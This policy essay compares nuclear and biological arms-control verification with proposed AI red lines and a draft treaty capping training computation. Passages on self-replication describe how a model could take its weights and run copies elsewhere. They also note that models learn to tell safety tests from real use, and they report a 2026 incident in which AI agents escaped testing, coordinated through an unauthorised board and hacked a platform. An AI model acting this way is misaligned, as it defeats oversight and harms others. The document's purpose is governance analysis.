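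In 1991 the parties to the convention set up an official group of experts to evaluate possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and produced a consensus report, as the experts of 1958 had done. Diplomats then negotiated a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Compliance and verification are still on the agenda of a working group that had five negotiating days left after its August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Agreement among official experts does not reliably lead to a treaty, even when most states ask for the next step.

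### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. It therefore seems to have signed with no intention of complying. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the government expected a major war. Scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to try to create germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, although the stockpiles still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990.

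Other governments had some grounds for suspicion. After an accident in Sverdlovsk caused an anthrax outbreak in 1979, American officials complained repeatedly, but their complaints did not lead to an inspection, and Soviet diplomats accused them of harming the convention. The West learned far more in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

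Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until that March. Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but by 1996 its negotiators had let the talks on the details fail. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for the United States to show that it was complying. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that an American offensive programme continued in secret. A government that believed this would have had no way to check it. The deception ended in 1971, once the White House and the CIA found out. Leitenberg thinks it did not influence the Soviet decision, because the available Politburo documents never mention it and Soviet intelligence never found a site where such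 work could be happening.

### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of an army. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation for the rarity of arms control, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, and even very intrusive inspections cost little compared with an arms race or a war.

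Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can respond with war or an arms race of its own. If information from monitoring gives neither side a military advantage, a state will keep the agreement when the expected penalty for cheating is at least as large as the expected profit:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In this simplified notation, λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value both sides save by avoiding conflict, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the discount factor for the future, slightly below 1.

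Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and the discount is negligible. If λ is 0.1, cheating has an expected profit of 4 and an expected penalty of 1 + 9τ, so the monitor needs to catch about a third of attempts. If the state can arm twice as quickly, so that λ is 0.2, the profit rises to 9 and the penalty becomes 2 + 8τ, so the monitor needs to catch seven-eighths of attempts.

States can sometimes reach this level of detection with satellites and spies alone. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement monitored this way a "closed deal", and the 1963 treaty, which each side monitored from outside, fits the description. When satellites and spies are not enough, states need an "open deal" with inspections, but the more these reveal, the more tempted the monitoring state is to exploit what it learns. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to reassure one side is still safe for the other. The model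 implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The best historical support comes from Iraq, whose government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman draw on captured recordings in which Saddam Hussein and his officials worry that inspections would endanger the regime. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

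Engineers can help ease the trade-off, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They settled on more limited visits and a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor was only part of the reason for the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also decided that its military was exaggerating the danger of inspections.

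The Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed without adequate monitoring, is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model. A deal in the model means actual restraint, and the Soviet Union did not restrain itself. The United States did, but it had little wish for the weapons, and Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside because a state that does not want to arm needs no deal. Their model also assumes that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new weapon to gain bargaining power. The Soviet Union kept its weapons secret, which would reduce the chance of a penalty and make an unmonitored ban even weaker than the formula implies.

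### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which features of a technology make the trade-off severe. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the paper uses two more specific measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by physical features, production methods, deployment patterns and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they may learn more secrets while looking when integration is high.

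Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Large warships are easy to recognise, so states could limit them without inspections. Civilian nuclear plants can make material for bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so states can accept inspectors there without exposing the rest of their armed forces or economy. They call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody could verify it.

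The theory helps explain why that verification was so hard, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker than it looks. The dead zone has five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe count the one treaty among them as support for their prediction because it worked badly. They also hold politics constant, although they acknowledge that it matters. Rockets show that a technology can change category. In 1964 American intelligence could not easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the launchers had become larger and visibly different, and limits on missiles followed.

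Neither theory was designed for nuclear tests or data centres, but both can be applied to them:

| | Atmospheric nuclear test | Fermenter | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | The explosion and its debris | The building, but not what is growing inside | The building and its power supply, but not the computation |
| Military and civilian uses | Both banned, so monitors need not tell them apart | Vaccines, beer and weapons agents can come from the same equipment | The same chips can serve companies, armies and spies |
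| Secrets at risk in an inspection | None, because no visit is necessary | Industrial processes and biodefence work | Model designs, military projects and intelligence work |
| Likely result | An agreement monitored from outside | No reliable agreement | No reliable agreement unless inspectors can check the computation without seeing the secrets |

Underground tests are harder to monitor than atmospheric ones because inspectors might have to search a large area of another country. Data centres are harder still because their secrets are on the same machines that monitors need to check, whereas inspectors looking for a test site could have avoided nearby missile bases.

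Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" for international controls on AI. They reason that the only signs of a military purpose may be in a system's code, which states will refuse to show. They are extrapolating, because their data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them but not components such as microprocessors. Their argument also concerns military uses of AI. A limit on the size of training runs would not require a monitor to find out what a model was for, although checking the size could still expose secrets. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that use technology to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, as the missile sensor did, and that let the inspected state check what leaves the building. He considers it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government.

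Without such a separation, he expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving doubts about compliance that critics in the other country use to demand more access. As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Others could then observe the effects of a violation without entering a laboratory, but only after the damage had happened.

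### Whether cheating pays

In May 2026 the R Street Institute, an American think tank, used the convention to argue against signing any AI agreement with China. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways a treaty can hurt those who keep it. A party may leave openly, as Japan did in 1934 when it abandoned the naval limits agreed in Washington in 1922, or stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. In both cases, the paper argues, the honest parties hold back while a rival pulls ahead. R Street thinks AI is especially vulnerable to this because a research programme that obeys a treaty would look the same as one that breaks it, and AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage to measure. R Street instead supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels.

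The naval example does not fit R Street's explanation, which blames both failures on the difficulty of verification. Other governments could see battleships under construction, and Japan announced its withdrawal. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with restraining the great powers for more than a decade.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide a huge violation for years, but it is weaker evidence that cheating is advantageous, because it is hard to identify any benefit the Soviet Union got from it. The United States had renounced these weapons before the convention existed, so the treaty was not what restrained it. Soviet delivery systems threatened Europe and China, but could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The Soviet Union also could not use the weapons as a deterrent while denying that it had them.

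A government could gain much more by cheating on an AI agreement. It could use a secretly trained model for research, intelligence or cyber operations without revealing that the model existed, while its rivals would have given up something they valued. The R Street argument is therefore stronger for AI than for its historical examples, provided that monitors cannot detect the violation. But the argument does not justify R Street's advice that negotiators should avoid even "verifiable metrics". The objection about hidden cheating does not apply to a metric that can be verified, which leaves only the separate worry that any limit would let other countries catch up with the United States.

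Defenders of the convention reply that it set a norm. Zanders points out that no state, whether or not it has joined, will admit to an offensive biological weapons programme. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties on 7 December 2026 that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, but warned that it has no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

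The norm had some force, since Soviet leaders went to great trouble to hide their weapons program and lied about it when challenged. But it affected their statements more than the program itself. The convention also does not fully explain the absence of biological warfare, because the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of these weapons in 1925 and the prohibition on poison in war is older still. An AI treaty would have no such history. Companies and governments advertise their largest models, so a rule against large training runs would have to create the stigma that the convention inherited.

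AI hardware is easier to find than a fermenter, because a large training run needs a visible data centre and its chips come from a concentrated industry. A secret AI programme on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore less likely to escape notice. But the Soviet programme also had large plants, some of which passed as civilian, and finding a plant did not establish what its owners intended to make there. Easier detection therefore helps most if an agreement limits the amount of computation regardless of its purpose.

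Such a rule would also stop useful civilian work. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could not tell civilian vehicle production from preparation for war. In principle, those powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. That ban would have been easier to monitor, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries as well as tanks.

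## AI red lines and the search for a prohibited act

Monitors of a nuclear test ban look for an explosion. Supporters of an AI treaty have to say what its monitors would look for, and most propose a list of red lines, which are AI behaviours, capabilities or uses that signatories say they will never allow.

### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

At the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

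- have the ability to make copies of itself or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", which covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence"
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
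- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
- be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system could do, even if it never does so. The one on power concerns what a system does, and someone would have to decide how much influence is undue. The one on weapons depends on how much more people can do with the system's help than without it.

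The scientists knew they had no tests for most of this. They asked for ways to put the lines into practice before any system was likely to cross one. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.

At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed adding early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the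 world to mitigate extreme risks*. The 2026 meeting in London was mostly about defence. The group warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It gave priority to protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on advanced models and developing better evaluations, all of which countries can do without agreeing on a prohibited act.

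A much larger group took up red lines in September 2025, when the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but the call does not specify any. Its organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They report that six workshops in five countries all identified the same six areas of concern, including cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. These areas would still need much more definition to become a list of prohibited acts. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, and its specific red lines had notable support from participants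 but not full consensus.

Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's Call to Action asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

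The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published a broader proposal in October 2025, the text of which appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Governments would lift the prohibition only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, along with "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

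### Bans on a use, a capability or an activity

The Global Call divides red lines into limits on uses, meaning what people may do with AI, and limits on behaviours, meaning what AI systems can do. A treaty could also forbid an activity in AI development, such as a very large training run.

| | Use | Capability or behaviour | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | An AI system that can replicate itself without authorisation | A training run above a set amount of computation |
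| Who crosses the line | A government, company or user | The AI system, perhaps against its developer's wishes | The developer |
| What a monitor would examine | Procedures and the software in service | The model itself, through tests | Chips, power supplies and computing records |
| Main weakness | The same software may serve permitted and forbidden uses | Tests may miss an ability | Computation is only a rough guide to danger |

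Bans on uses of AI are the easiest to write. The United States and China, for example, have already agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) give a reason to prefer such bans when they argue, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, that the threat from AI depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape. But to check such a ban, a monitor would have to see inside a command centre or a police database, and few governments would allow that. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same problem because what it forbids also depends on purpose.

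Bans on capabilities are harder to write, partly because many of them compare AI with something that changes. One of the Global Call's examples is an AI system that finds and exploits unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Whether a model crosses this line depends on how fast other people repair their software. A legal model could become illegal within months because a few large companies had cut their security staff. The Beijing red line on weapons has the same problem, because it depends on what people can do without AI, which varies with the textbooks and laboratories they have.

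The superintelligence statement is worded as a ban on development, but it defines what is banned by the ability of the finished system. A developer could be certain of having broken the ban only after succeeding. Negotiators would therefore have to forbid an earlier step that a monitor can measure, and the usual candidate is a training run above a certain size. The treaty would also need to define superintelligence, because governments do not all use the word in the same way. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

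The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement does not specify which country's public must consent, or how many scientists must agree for there to be a consensus.

### Who would notice a self-replicating model

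The Beijing statement and the Global Call both include a red line on self-replication, but their conditions differ. The Beijing version requires human "approval and assistance", while the Global Call's example would ban systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". Suppose a company tells an AI agent to build a better successor and then leaves it to work alone. The company has authorised the work but not assisted with it, so the Beijing line, read literally, forbids such an agent and the Global Call's does not. AI companies have commercial reasons to automate their research like this, so the difference would matter in a negotiation.

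It is also unclear what counts as being able to replicate. Copying a model's file is trivial, but to spread beyond its developer's control, a model would have to get hold of its own weights, move them to another data centre, buy or steal time on the chips there, and start a working copy. Its chance of success depends on both its skill and how well people guard the weights and the chips. The same model might therefore cross the red line only if the company holding it is careless.

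Seismologists can time an underground explosion to within seconds, but no one can date an AI system's ability to replicate itself that precisely. The ability may develop gradually during training, or appear months after release when a user connects the model to better tools. The Global Call's organisers cite a forecast that AI systems could become able to spread across the internet by themselves as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the median estimate. Experts might disagree about the year even after it happened.

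If an AI model gained a prohibited capability, the developer's own staff would probably be the first to know. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, experts on nuclear and biological weapons expect AI companies to be the first to recognise new capabilities in those fields. Other governments would not detect an unused capability, because it gives off no signal. American stations could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet help, but a ban on an AI capability would depend on developers reporting their own violations or letting outsiders test their models.

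Testers could put a model on a sealed network, give it access to its weights and some computing accounts, and tell it to set up a copy of itself elsewhere. If it succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed with those tools and instructions. In the text that Gardels published, the scientists in Venice conceded that testing gives "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". Fattahi (2026) notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that report, that models are also learning to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. A state can hide a nuclear test in a cavity, but the rock doesn't behave differently because a seismometer is nearby. Seismologists can also estimate the largest explosion they might miss, which is about 500 tonnes for the international network. AI testers have no comparable figure.

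Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see this as a general difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and they think AI has no equivalent that would reveal harm before it occurs. One of their examples suggests what a solution would look like. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told the banned Soviet SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They did not have to wait for a launch, so a treaty can ban a dangerous object as well as an event if the object has a distinctive signature. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a neural network do, might one day find such a signature for a dangerous ability, but Fujimoto and Benz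 think the field's methods do not yet give evidence that AI experts would universally accept.

A government that sets off a nuclear device does so deliberately, even if the yield turns out slightly over a limit such as the 150 kilotons agreed in 1974. An AI developer could cross a red line without intending to, for example by training a model to write software and then discovering that it can also replicate itself. If discovering that ability proves a violation, the developer has a reason not to test for it. The early-warning thresholds from Venice would reduce this problem, because a developer would have to act while its model was still legal. But they work only if abilities grow slowly enough for a test to catch a model between the threshold and the red line.

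A ban on AI escaping its testing environment would be closer to a test ban. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped theirs, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in September (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). That month Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines and said that AI which "escapes its testing environment" is too powerful (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

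An escape like this has a date and a victim, so it is as definite an event as an explosion, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish what happened. OpenAI confirmed the July escape, but fifteen American state attorneys general still had to demand the preservation of evidence, because the records of what an AI agent did are usually on private computers. Debris from an atmospheric nuclear test, by contrast, drifts into other countries. Those countries can also learn of a weapon from a test before anyone uses it against them, whereas by the time a monitor learns of an escape, the AI system may already be doing the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent.

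### Negotiating from a shared goal

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks governments should start negotiating before anyone has solved these problems. He argues that countries reach strong treaties when they largely share clear goals. They first need to know whether AI poses a common danger that requires action and whether an agreement could be verified and enforced. He thinks experts have answered yes to both. The exact rules can come later, and many treaties include procedures for updating them. For AI, the goal would be that nobody builds superintelligence until everyone can be sure it is safe. If a company found a way around the rules, governments would order it to stop and then change the rules.

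Manheim contrasts the pandemic treaty with nuclear treaties. In 2021 members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a pandemic treaty, but not on what it should achieve, and he considers the result almost empty. Nuclear powers shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war and worked towards it through many separate treaties. He thinks a country that tries to impose a complete solution before negotiations start will usually fail, as the United States did with the Baruch Plan of 1946. For the same reason, he doubts that the complete drafts of an AI treaty now in circulation will determine what a real one contains.

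The test-ban record supports part of this. Diplomats began negotiating in 1958 before settling how many inspections to allow or whether to exempt peaceful explosions, and even the 1996 comprehensive treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

But the governments of 1958 started from almost the opposite position to the one Manheim describes. They agreed on what a nuclear test was but did not share a goal. The Soviet government wanted an end to testing as a stand-alone measure, while the American government was divided about whether it wanted one at all. When the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, everyone knew what it was promising to stop, so the experts who met that July could go straight to how to detect a test. AI experts whose governments had agreed only to prevent unsafe superintelligence would first have to choose what to detect. Their governments would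 care a great deal about that choice, since a limit on training runs and a limit on what models may do could affect different companies and countries.

The details that the diplomats left for later also mattered. The governments never agreed, for example, on whether to allow three inspections or seven. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to what Manheim recommends, since its parties agreed on a goal in the early 1970s and left verification for later, though they are still discussing it.

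It is also doubtful that governments now share the goal. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Some analysts reject the idea that states have a common interest in limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the observation that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it.

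Manheim has a good answer to people who refuse to discuss a treaty until they see its rules. He may also be right that a clear goal would make governments look harder for a workable rule. But a goal does not specify which act scientists should detect. The scientists of 1958 knew from the start that they had to detect nuclear explosions.

### Acting before the technology is settled

Some arms control scholars would rather influence AI before governments try to limit it by treaty, an approach Shaw, Herzog and Potter call anticipatory arms control. The aim is to agree on restraint before a technology is "already militarized or difficult to restrict". They think traditional treaties suit AI badly because those treaties limit things that states can define and monitor, whereas AI's most important effects may appear in the other systems it changes. A model will be much harder to restrict once nuclear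 planners have adopted it or biologists have built it into their laboratories. Existing institutions are also slow to respond. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft and then failed to agree on a final document.

In April 2026 the James Martin Center, an American institute where all three scholars work, brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories to Asilomar in California. Biologists held a famous conference there in 1975 on the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The organisers of the 2026 meeting later published seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Most of them state aims or duties that no inspector could check for breaches, such as that AI must protect human survival. The principle that nuclear weapons use must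 remain under "meaningful human control" comes closest to naming a prohibited act, and it bans a way of using AI.

The more promising part of the proposal is a permanent forum in which AI developers and weapons experts would work out thresholds for particular dangers. Weapons experts know which steps in making a bomb or a pathogen are hardest, so they could help design a test of whether a model makes one of those steps easier, which is a much narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. The answer would be sensitive, however, because a published test could show a would-be weapon maker where to get help.

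Governments have sometimes accepted limits in advance, as they did in 1963 with nuclear tests in deep space, but neither superpower depended on those tests. AI companies, by contrast, already earn money from their most capable models. Shaw and colleagues also admit that many firms and investors do not yet see restraint on nuclear and biological risks as their responsibility.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for arms control, because countries are still working out how they want to use AI in their security policies. For now they favour confidence-building measures, in which rivals share more information about their military AI without accepting limits on it. Governments could begin these measures without agreeing on a prohibited act, although sharing information does not by itself restrain anyone.

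Shaw and colleagues hope their meetings will become for AI what Pugwash was for nuclear weapons, and a second conference is due in April 2027. The participants at Asilomar still have to choose what to look for, a question already settled for the Pugwash scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations in 1962 to detect underground explosions.

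## A ban on large training runs

The AI proposal most like a test ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty's main prohibition is on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A monitor could establish a violation by counting operations, without judging whether the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

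| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

For a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Another version of the article, published online by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would let a run go ahead if the inspecting agency has not replied within thirty days, unless the agency asks for more time.

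The limit is well below the size of current training runs. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By 1974 the superpowers had little need for tests above the 150-kiloton limit, whereas AI companies still rely on large runs to improve their products. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because they expected better algorithms to make smaller runs more capable.

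The draft would also let an international body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. Inspectors would have trouble with a large "medical" model that turned out to be good at many other things, much as test-ban monitors would have had trouble with peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Chips and inspectors

Monitors have to know where the chips are before they can count operations. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

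Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The legal limit of 16 chips is far below the size they are confident anyone could find, so they rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers to find smaller clusters.

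A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, monitor their use and review the thresholds. If it could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would supervise this body, and either country could veto its decisions. Countries could ask for short-notice inspections of suspected sites, up to twenty a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Test-ban diplomats also argued over such vetoes. The draft tries to compensate for them by sending both countries all the data that the technical body collects, so that their own intelligence agencies can check it.

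The draft also permits sabotage or military attack, as a last resort, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The 1963 treaty had nothing comparable.

### What sixteen chips can do

If H100s in a real training run average half their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would take:

- 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days, to reach 10²² FLOP
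- 125 million seconds, or about four years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues get half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Under either assumption, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could secretly pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to complete a forbidden run.

This protection depends on small clusters staying separate. A hundred hidden clusters of sixteen chips each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if they worked as one machine. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that, but companies and smaller groups are publishing distributed training methods that need less communication between sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, further lowering the legal limit on cluster size, or asking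 internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might evade their search.

### A limit that loosens by itself

A limit on training FLOP weakens every year, because better algorithms and training data let developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP. A limit on nuclear test yield doesn't weaken in this way, since one set in 1974 would still allow explosions of only the same size today.

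One advantage of a FLOP limit is that an AI developer can count operations during a run and stop before reaching the limit, whereas nuclear weapon designers could not predict a test's yield exactly.

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, based on a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. After four years, an ability that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s could do that training in about 18 days instead of four years.

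The best current estimate is much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho also led the study behind the threefold figure, which did not fully cover the training that developers now do after a model's first large run. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, has also revised his view. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and he expects about 20-fold for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

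| Yearly fall in the computation needed | FLOP needed after two years for what took 10²⁴ | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9.8 years |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| **10-fold (best estimate)** | **10²²** | **2 years** |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

By the best estimate, the hundredfold gap between monitored and forbidden training runs disappears in two years, less than half the time the draft's figure implies.

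The exact number deserves little weight. Companies often keep their training computation secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the estimates rest on few data points. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the sources still disagree by an order of magnitude. The rate may also differ between abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of initial training. On four of six benchmarks, results from earlier models predicted the best scores of later ones well, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising. A FLOP limit might therefore remain effective for some abilities but not for others.

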